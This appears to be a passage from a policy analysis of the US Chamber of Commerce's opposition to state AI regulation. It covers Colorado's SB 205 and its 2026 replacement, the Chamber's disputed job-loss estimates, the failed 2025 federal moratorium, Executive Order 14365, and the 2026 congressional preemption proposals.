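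Supporters of state laws see a practical need for them. The Economic Policy Institute's *How a ban on enforcing state AI regulation harms worker power* notes that major employers increasingly use software to decide whom to interview, hire and promote. It argues that the Trump administration is weakening federal protection against discrimination. In April 2025, Trump told federal agencies to make disparate impact cases a low priority.

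### The repeal of SB 205

SB 205 never took effect. It was due to start on 1 February 2026, but the Colorado General Assembly delayed it to June 2026 in a special session in August 2025. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler notes that the law drew heavy industry criticism and a federal lawsuit. On 14 May 2026 Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, which had broad bipartisan support, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*.

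The new law drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, as DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) explains. Its remaining requirements are mainly notice, record-keeping and human review, according to Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law*. It applies where automated tools "materially influence" a consequential decision. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by Elon Musk's company x.AI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

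The repeal removed the part of the law that the Chamber disliked most. The Chamber's lobbying may have helped, but Polis had doubts about SB 205 from the day he signed it, and Colorado businesses also opposed it. The Chamber kept lobbying in the state. The day before Polis signed the replacement, Richards (2026) asked him in *Veto of HB 26-1210 from Governor Polis* to veto another bill, on the use of algorithms to set prices and wages.

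### California and New York

California's privacy regulator finished its rules on automated decisions in September 2025. They require businesses to tell people before using automated technology to make significant decisions about them, and in many cases to let them opt out. Crenshaw and Richards complain that the regulator turned "a single line" of the state's privacy act into a ten-page rule that would cost businesses more than half a billion dollars. But that line specifically required the regulator to write rules on opting out of automated decisions.

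They also say that California's small businesses will pay nearly $16,000 a year, and that a local coffee shop in another state will hesitate to use AI to expand across state lines. The $16,000 covers new privacy and cybersecurity requirements as well as the AI rules. California's privacy act exempts most small companies. It applies mainly to businesses with more than about $26 million in annual revenue, or with personal data on at least 100,000 people or households, and few coffee shops meet either threshold.

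In August 2024 the Chamber asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto California's SB 1047 if it passed (Chamber, 2024). The bill would have required developers to write safety plans for AI models that cost more than $100 million to train, and to be able to shut those models down. The Chamber called the bill premature, said it would duplicate federal work and feared that it would deter developers from releasing open-source models, which small businesses rely on.

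The worry about open-source models was fair, since a developer cannot shut down copies that other people have downloaded. The argument about duplication became weaker five months later, when Trump revoked Biden's AI order. After Newsom vetoed the bill, the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber), a separate group, asked that future state policies "conform to national standards".

A year later Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53 (Office of the Governor of California, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025). It requires large developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks, release reports on their models and tell the state about critical safety incidents (Latham & Watkins, *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, 2025). The US Chamber does not appear to have taken a public position on the bill. An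 analysis for the California State Assembly lists CalChamber, CCIA and the trade group TechNet as opposed unless the bill was amended.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act also covers only the largest developers, which must publish and follow safety plans and report serious incidents. Several technology associations opposed it in a letter posted by the R Street Institute (2025), but the Chamber was not among them. In November 2025, Crenshaw and Richards wrote that the State Assembly had sent Governor Kathy Hochul a bill that "aims to hamper AI investment". They did not name the bill but almost certainly meant the RAISE Act, which was awaiting her decision. Hochul signed it in December, after negotiating changes that brought it closer to SB 53.

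### The cost estimates

The same November 2025 article contains the Chamber's main economic evidence against state AI laws. It builds on *Unintended Costs* (Young, McKennie and Hereford, 2025), the Common Sense Institute's study of SB 205. Both analyses used a model from REMI, a company that sells software for simulating regional economies. The user enters a change, such as higher costs for hospitals, and the model calculates how that affects prices, investment and jobs. The model cannot determine whether the law would cause that change.

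| Estimate | Assumption put into the model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Young and colleagues: businesses that use AI | Production costs rise 1% in six Colorado industries | About 40,000 jobs, over $4 billion of GDP and nearly $7 billion of output lost in 2030 |
| Young and colleagues: human resources only | Spending on HR technology rises 10%, or $99.4 million | 1,480 jobs and $171 million of GDP lost in 2030 |
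| Young and colleagues: technology sector | The sector's contribution to growth falls by 40% | 30,359 jobs and $5.5 billion of GDP lost in 2030 |
| Crenshaw and Richards: investment | Small businesses' AI investment slows by 0.17% nationwide | 92,000 jobs lost |
| Crenshaw and Richards: productivity | Productivity falls by 1% nationwide | Up to 713,000 jobs and $53.7 billion of GDP lost by 2030 |

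The 40,000-job estimate therefore depends on an assumed 1 percent rise in costs, which Young and colleagues did not measure. They chose that figure because they had little data and wanted to show that "even a minimal cost burden" would do damage. But 1 percent of all production costs is not minimal. A hospital that spends $500 million a year would have to spend another $5 million every year, however little it used AI for decisions about patients. When Young and colleagues instead estimated what employers would spend on compliance in human resources, their estimate fell to 1,480 jobs. That estimate covers only part of the law and also rests on a guess, but it starts from the work the law required.

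Crenshaw and Richards made a more basic mistake with productivity. They write that the institute "projects a 1% decline in productivity in Colorado", but Young and colleagues described that figure as an assumption. They took it from a Florida study by the James Madison Institute (2025) and showed what it would mean if the same thing happened in Colorado. The Chamber presented the figure as a finding about SB 205, then applied it to the whole country.

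The 0.17 percent figure is also doubtful. Even if small businesses invested $100 billion a year in AI, a 0.17 percent cut would be $170 million, or less than $2,000 for each of the 92,000 lost jobs. Crenshaw and Richards don't explain where their number came from. It may be a mistake for 17 percent, the fall in European venture capital deals that Young and colleagues took from research on the EU's privacy law. A 17 percent cut would be about $185,000 per job, which is much more plausible.

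The national totals are too low to be consistent with the Colorado figures, given the state's share of the economy. The U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Gross Domestic Product* series puts Colorado's GDP at $584 billion in 2025, which is 1.9 percent of the bureau's $30.8 trillion figure for the country. At that share, a loss of 40,000 jobs and $4 billion in GDP in Colorado would correspond to about 2.1 million jobs and $210 billion nationally. The Chamber's highest national estimate is a third of that for jobs and a quarter for GDP.

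One reason for the gap is that the Chamber modeled a different change. Another is that Young and colleagues expected businesses to leave Colorado for states with lighter rules, which they could not do if every state had the same rules. Many of the 40,000 jobs might therefore have moved to other states. Those jobs equal about 1.3 percent of Colorado's 2.97 million nonfarm jobs, as counted in the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis' *All Employees* series.

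The Chamber's national estimate is harder to reconcile with the James Madison Institute's estimate for Florida. Using the same 1 percent assumption, the institute estimated that Florida alone would lose $38 billion in GDP and 54,000 jobs a year. The Chamber's estimate has 13 times as many lost jobs but only 1.4 times the lost GDP, although Florida makes up about 6 percent of the US economy.

No independent economist appears to have reviewed the Chamber's calculation. The Colorado Sun's *Colorado’s AI-regulation missteps offer lessons for state and federal lawmakers* (2026), an opinion piece that the Colorado Chamber of Commerce reposted, cites a loss of 30,000 jobs and $5.5 billion. These figures match the institute's technology-sector estimate, so they add no independent support. Young and colleagues also left out most effects on consumers, including any benefit from fairer decisions, so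 their study could not show whether the law was worth its cost.

### The small-business surveys

The Chamber's other evidence comes from its yearly surveys of small businesses. In a June 2025 letter to the Senate, the Chamber (2025) wrote that 25 percent of small-business owners were not using AI tools because of legal or compliance worries. U.S. Black Chambers (2025), another business association, also cited this result.

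When the Chamber announced its 2024 survey, it said that nearly all small businesses already used AI-enabled tools, which does not fit well with either version. The 25 percent may refer only to businesses that did not use generative AI. About 60 percent of small businesses did not use it that year, and 25 percent of those would be about 15 percent of all small businesses.

The 2025 survey, conducted between 6 and 26 June, covered 3,870 businesses with fewer than 250 employees, according to IPWatchdog's *U.S. Chamber Report* (2025). The share concerned about differing state laws had risen 14 points to 65 percent. Crenshaw and Richards write that a third of owners would scale down their use of AI if they had to comply with rules like those in Colorado and California, and that another fifth would be less likely to use it at all.

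These answers are good evidence that many owners are worried, which alone can make a business put off buying software, but not of what the laws cost. In June 2025 Colorado's law had not taken effect and California had not finished its rules, so owners were predicting how they would react to requirements that few had faced. Many would have been exempt from California's rules. Worry had not visibly slowed adoption either. According to the Chamber (2025), the share of small businesses using generative AI rose from 40 to 58 percent in the same year that concern about state laws rose from 51 to 65 percent. Legal bills and staff hours from businesses that had complied would be more useful evidence of the laws' cost.

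### The New York City testimony

Tomkowitz (2026), a senior director at the Chamber's C_TEC, submitted testimony in October 2026 on ten AI bills before the New York City Council. He objected most strongly to a bill that would require an outside body to validate AI systems before their sale or use. He said this could amount to advance approval, even for low-risk products, and instead proposed "a risk-based assessment and documentation framework" for clearly defined high-risk uses. The Chamber had asked Governor Polis to veto Colorado's SB 205, which had similar requirements but also included a duty to prevent discrimination.

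Tomkowitz also opposed letting individuals sue AI companies and paying bounties to whistleblowers. He argued that both would encourage speculative lawsuits without necessarily making AI safer. Bounties may well attract weak claims, but they also give employees a reason to risk their careers, which legal protection alone may not. He did support emergency planning by the city and protection for employees and contractors who report public safety concerns in good faith. He backed the aims of reporting AI incidents and banning harmful deepfakes, but wanted narrower rules and more time for companies to check the facts.

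He then suggested that the council consider whether it needed the bills at all, since the state had "recently enacted the RAISE Act". Eleven months earlier, the Chamber had described New York's bill as an attempt to hamper investment. Hochul's changes may explain some of the shift, and a company can dislike a state law but still prefer it to having both a state law and a city one. Because the RAISE Act covers only the largest developers and the most serious risks, its enactment is a reasonable argument against a second set of safety rules for those developers, but it has little to do with the council's bills about chatbots, AI advertisements and deepfakes.

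## The 2025 moratorium proposal and the push for federal preemption

In May 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI rules into the budget package that Trump called his "big, beautiful bill". The moratorium was meant to stop nearly all state AI laws at once, whereas vetoes and amendments could stop only one at a time. The House passed the package that month by one vote.

### What the moratorium would have done

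The House text would have barred states and localities from enforcing laws that regulate AI models, AI systems or "automated decision systems". The last term covered software that produces a score, classification or recommendation to guide or replace a human decision. States could still have passed such laws, but could not have enforced them until 2035.

The House exempted laws that mainly help companies deploy AI, laws with criminal penalties, and general laws that treat AI like any other technology doing a comparable job. States could still have sued a company for falsely advertising an AI product, but California could not have enforced its rule that clinics disclose when they use AI to communicate with patients, one of the laws California Democrats defended in a letter posted by the Office of Rep. Matsui (2025). Analysts thought the proposal could affect as many as 700 existing or pending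 state laws, according to PYMNTS's *Bipartisan Group of State AGs Press Congress to Nix 10-Year Moratorium* (2025).

The budget package needed only a simple majority in the Senate, but the Byrd Rule keeps provisions that mainly concern matters other than the budget out of such bills. Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, therefore turned the ban into a condition on federal money. His version of 5 June covered $500 million in new funds for the BEAD broadband program, as Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'* recounts. Only states that wanted a share would have to stop enforcing their AI laws. The Senate's parliamentarian accepted this approach. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, said that a later draft put the program's whole $42 billion at stake.

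### The Chamber's campaign and the vote

On 6 June, Richards (2025) published an article for C_TEC in support of the moratorium, which he said would give Congress "breathing room" to write a federal framework. Three days later, the Chamber (2025) sent Senate leaders a coalition letter in favor of the full ten years. The letter did not mention the broadband condition.

It has 187 names, from six national associations, including the Chamber, and 181 state and local groups in 44 states. The chamber for Grand Forks and East Grand Forks is listed under both Minnesota and North Dakota, so at most 186 separate organizations signed. California accounts for 33 of the names and Colorado for two, though no Colorado chamber had signed the 2023 letter against state rules. The other five national signers represent career colleges, oil producers, meat companies, wholesalers and food equipment makers. No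 national technology association signed. The list supports the Chamber's claim that the issue worries ordinary businesses, but it doesn't show how many of them had dealt with a state AI law.

Apart from the small-business survey, the letter's evidence concerned AI's expected economic benefits rather than the cost of state laws. It cited a forecast by the consultancy PwC that AI would add $15.7 trillion to the global economy by 2030, and a finding by the software company Salesforce that 91 percent of small and medium businesses using AI expected it to raise revenue.

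On 30 June Bradley (2025), the Chamber's policy chief, made a last appeal for the moratorium, calling it a "national learning period" and objecting to the word "ban". He did not say how many years it should last. By then Cruz had agreed with Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, to cut the moratorium to five years and exempt certain state laws. Blackburn had argued that the Senate text would undermine laws on children's online safety and consumer privacy. The deal collapsed that night, and Blackburn joined Cantwell in an amendment to strike the moratorium.

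The Senate passed the amendment by 99 votes to 1 early on 1 July. Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote against, according to Inside Privacy. Axios (2025) reported that Republican opponents valued their own states' AI laws and disliked the risk to popular internet grants. The tally exaggerates opposition to preemption, since Cruz voted to strike his own provision once the deal had failed. But the opposition was broad. It included 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, a statement from Cantwell's side.

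### The argument and its critics

Bradley argued that AI is "borderless by nature" and that the Constitution lets Congress regulate interstate commerce. The National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL, 2025) called the House provision an overreach into state authority and said that a technology with such varied effects required "legislative flexibility". Bradley was right about Congress's power, but that does not settle whether Congress should use it. Loans and medicines also cross state lines, but states still regulate lenders and pharmacists. In June, 260 state legislators from all 50 states asked Congress to drop the moratorium. They wanted to be able to protect residents from deepfake scams, algorithmic discrimination and job losses, StateScoop reported. The group included 130 Republicans, 129 Democrats and one independent, according to Public Citizen's *Congress Should Heed State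 Lawmakers’ Request to Oppose AI Preemption*.

The Chamber then argued that conflicting rules hurt small firms most, because they have the least money for lawyers. That may well be true of rules that do conflict, but the moratorium would have suspended AI-specific rules whether or not they conflicted, and for the largest developers as well as small firms. In their letter, the attorneys general called its likely effect "sweeping and wholly destructive of reasonable state efforts" to prevent known harms. Blackburn's example was Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which forbids using AI to copy a person's voice or likeness without permission. The law matters a great deal to Nashville's musicians, and it adds no costs for a small business such as a bakery that uses a scheduling app. Congress could have met the Chamber's concern more directly by exempting small businesses from state AI laws.

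Most of the dispute was about timing. The Chamber said Congress needed time, and pointed to a bipartisan Senate "road map", a House task force on AI and the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a new federal law against publishing real or AI-made intimate images without consent. The attorneys general replied that the bill removed state rules without proposing any "regulatory scheme to replace or supplement" them. Blackburn made the same point at a hearing, saying "we can't call for a moratorium" until Congress had passed a preemptive law.

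The Chamber had no good answer to this. The House text set no deadline for Congress to act, and the moratorium would not have ended early if Congress failed to do so. The coalition letter said only that Congress would adopt rules "as necessary", which might mean none. The TAKE IT DOWN Act shows that Congress can pass an AI law, but that law is narrow and passed while states were free to legislate. A moratorium would also have weakened the industry's reason to accept federal rules, because companies would already have had relief from state ones. The best reply is that state laws are hard to remove once in force, so waiting for Congress lets the patchwork grow. That argument better supports a short pause tied to a particular federal bill than a ten-year moratorium that isn't tied to any bill.

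### Does existing law suffice?

Finally, the Chamber argued that people would stay protected in the meantime. Richards cited Khan, whom the Chamber had fought for most of her time at the FTC, as saying that AI does not operate in a legal vacuum. He and Bradley added that state attorneys general could still enforce general laws on consumer protection, privacy and discrimination. They read the House text fairly on this point, and the attorneys general overstated their case when they wrote that Americans would be "entirely unprotected". Bradley also overstated his case. He listed copyright among the laws that state attorneys general enforce, but copyright is federal law, and copyright owners do most of the enforcing. He also credited federal regulators, "including the Federal Trade Commission", with policing civil rights violations, though agencies other than the FTC handle most of those.

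The Chamber never denied that the FTC may sue a company that deceives its customers. It did deny that the agency may write rules for whole industries, and in 2023 it asked Congress to give the agency no new powers for the time being. These positions are compatible, since the Chamber can hold that the FTC already has enough authority. But an FTC limited in this way can do much less than the Chamber implied in June 2025. It can bring one case at a time, usually after the harm has occurred. If a landlord's screening software wrongly rejects a tenant and nobody has lied about the software, the FTC would have to show that the practice was unfair, which is a harder and less familiar claim than deception.

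The position on discrimination is harder to defend. In June the Chamber told senators not to worry about losing AI-specific rules to the moratorium, because discrimination law would still apply. But the intent test that Richards requested in October would have made that law much harder to use in cases about AI. Supporting both the moratorium and the intent test is consistent only if people don't need protection from unequal results that nobody intended. Some people hold that view, but neither Richards nor Bradley stated it in June.

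Richards's October letter also asked for relief from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which requires lenders to give specific reasons when they turn someone down. Richards wrote that this requirement limits the use of complex models whose outputs are difficult to explain, and he proposed an "explainability safe harbor" for lenders with internal controls. The difficulty is real, and he said lenders would still have to meet the act's transparency requirements. But the duty to give reasons is one of the clearest protections existing law gives people rejected by an algorithm, and the Chamber asked to soften it four months after telling the Senate that existing law was enough.

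### The second attempt

Trump's AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025 revived the idea through federal agencies. It told agencies to consider a state's AI rules when handing out some federal money, and asked the Federal Communications Commission, the telecommunications regulator, whether state AI laws interfered with its work. Bradley praised the plan the same day for "fixing a regulatory landscape hobbled by conflicting state-level laws", in a statement from the Chamber (2025). In November the Chamber cited the Common Sense Institute's study of Colorado's law in a filing to the commission. The commission's authority over a law on hiring software is doubtful, because its governing statute deals with communications by wire and radio.

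House Republican leaders meanwhile considered attaching preemption to the annual defense bill (Alvarez, *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, 2025). Trump asked Congress to do so, and dozens of state attorneys general objected again (Insurance Journal, *Dozens of State Attorneys General Urge Congress Not to Block AI Laws*, 2025). Congress left preemption out of the bill.

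On 11 December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365. It set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and barred states with "onerous" AI laws from receiving BEAD money left over after the networks are built. Crenshaw commended Trump in a statement from the Chamber (2025) that day but said it was "essential that Congress act" to make the policy permanent.

Crenshaw had good reason to want a statute, because an executive order cannot by itself cancel a state law, and the next president can revoke it, as Trump did with Biden's order. Federal law overrides state law under the Constitution, but it has to come from Congress or from an agency using power that Congress gave it. A president can tell the Justice Department to sue Colorado, but a court will decide whether Colorado's law stands. A president can also attach conditions to grants, within the limits Congress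 set. The WLF (2026), a legal foundation, concluded that preempting state AI laws would still take bipartisan compromise. Levy (2026) reported in *Some States Are Forging Ahead With AI Regulations* that states were regulating AI more six months after the order.

### The FTC's proposed policy statement

The order also told the FTC to explain when its ban on deception overrides state laws that require changes to "truthful outputs" of AI models. The agency published its proposal on 1 July 2026. Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) summarises the agency's reasoning that AI companies have led users to expect the most accurate answer the system can give, so a company deceives them if it secretly steers its model towards another goal, even to comply with a state law. Under this reasoning, the FTC Act overrides a state law that requires such deception because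 the two conflict.

If a developer secretly adjusts a hiring model so that men and women pass at more similar rates, because it fears liability in Colorado, then on the FTC's theory it has deceived any employer who expected the model to rank applicants purely by merit. But a developer that prominently tells employers about the adjustment deceives no one, and a state law against discrimination does not normally forbid that disclosure. Arnold & Porter note that the FTC could respond that such adjustments are hard to disclose fully, so the state law is still an obstacle to the federal one. The FTC concedes that the FTC Act does not expressly preempt state law. A policy statement only announces how an agency reads a statute, and judges may read the statute differently.

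Colorado is the FTC's main example, although the state had already replaced SB 205 with a milder law. The FTC objects that even the new law might make AI companies liable for discrimination by their customers. The Lawyers' Committee (2026), a civil rights group, warned in its comments that the policy would weaken civil rights protections, and pointed out that Trump's order gave the FTC no choice about issuing it.

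The Chamber does not appear to have commented on the proposal. Five years earlier it had accused Khan's FTC of taking direction from the White House, and in 2023 it had warned the agency not to stretch its mandate. This time the White House openly directed the agency, which interpreted a statute that does not mention AI as limiting state AI laws. The Chamber had wanted this result, which may explain its silence, though it could also have had doubts about a legal theory that exposes its members to FTC cases over how they tune their models.

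### Floor or ceiling

On 20 March 2026 the White House gave Congress a legislative framework for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Bradley welcomed it in a statement from the Chamber (2026) and promised to work with both parties. Blackburn had by then written her own draft. According to Biometric Update, it would also create "one federal rulebook", but it would impose a duty of care on AI developers, require safeguards for minors and end Section 230, the law that shields online platforms from liability for what their users post. In 2025 she had also wanted federal protections in place before state ones disappeared. The Chamber does not seem to have commented on the draft, but in its technology priorities for 2026 it told Congress to reject calls to repeal Section 230.

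In those priorities, the Chamber asked Congress to stop states from "enacting sweeping AI laws that impact other states", to rely on existing law and voluntary standards, and to pass new laws only to fill gaps, with the TAKE IT DOWN Act as the model. It would let states keep their general laws and, as Richards wrote in October 2025, their regulation of insurance. The House moratorium had no exception for insurance, although the McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945 might have protected state insurance rules anyway.

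The main bipartisan proposals in the House would instead place substantial federal duties on a few large developers. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue would have to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks, and could pay up to $1 million a day for violations. The draft would bar states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. In July the two introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which covers developers training models with more than 10^26 operations. It would require independent audits and let the Commerce Department suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic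 risk, according to BillTrack50.

| Proposal | State rules it would block | What states would keep |
|---|---|---|
| House moratorium, May 2025 | Nearly all AI-specific laws, for ten years | General laws and criminal penalties |
| Senate version, June 2025 | The same, in states that took new broadband money | All their laws, if they refused the money |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Laws on developing AI models, for three years | Laws on using and deploying AI |
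| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | New duties on developers for risk transparency, audits and incident reports | Consumer protection and laws protecting minors |
| FRONTIER Act as revised, November 2026 | Weaker rules on the same subjects | More protective laws |

None of the 2026 House proposals would do much about the laws the Chamber has complained about most. Colorado's law and California's rules on automated decisions mainly govern how businesses use AI, and the Great American AI Act draft expressly preserves state laws on use. The draft would mainly help the few companies that build the most advanced models and would do almost nothing for a small firm worried about its hiring software.

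Critics still thought the draft took too much from states. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that favors stricter AI rules, said it would turn a floor under state laws into a "federal ceiling". If a federal law gave developers ten days to report a serious accident, a state could require a report within three days under a floor but not under a ceiling. In June, 203 legislators from 42 states asked Congress to reject the preemption clause (Office of State Sen. Michael Moore, *203 Legislators Announce Opposition to Proposed AI Regulation Moratorium Policy*, 2026). Supporters of a ceiling answer that a floor would still leave a patchwork of stricter state laws. *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londono, 2026), the libertarian Cato Institute's response to Cantwell's own AI framework, argues that a federal law will help consumers and industry only if it is "unifying"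 and preemptive.

On 19 November Trahan revised her summary of the FRONTIER Act to make it a federal floor, which would let more protective state laws survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). She had not released the full text by the end of the month. The country's governors took a similar position that month. Stanciuc's *‘Humans must stay in control’* (2026) reports that they want federal rules for national risks and room for states to protect consumers, workers and children.

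The Chamber does not appear to have taken a public position on the Great American AI Act draft, either version of the FRONTIER Act or Cantwell's framework. The closest it has come is *Comments on AI Markup* (2026), a letter of 5 August 2026 on bills to protect children online. In it, Crenshaw asked for "a single national standard" on online privacy and content, enforced by the FTC and state attorneys general, with no private lawsuits. Such a standard would be a ceiling on state rules, but on a different subject, so it is unclear from the letter whether the Chamber would accept mandatory audits of the largest developers in return for a ceiling.

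Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November elections and take control in January 2027, as the law firm WilmerHale notes in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026). The FRONTIER Act was still in committee in late November. If it does not pass before the new Congress meets, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Any bill will still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.
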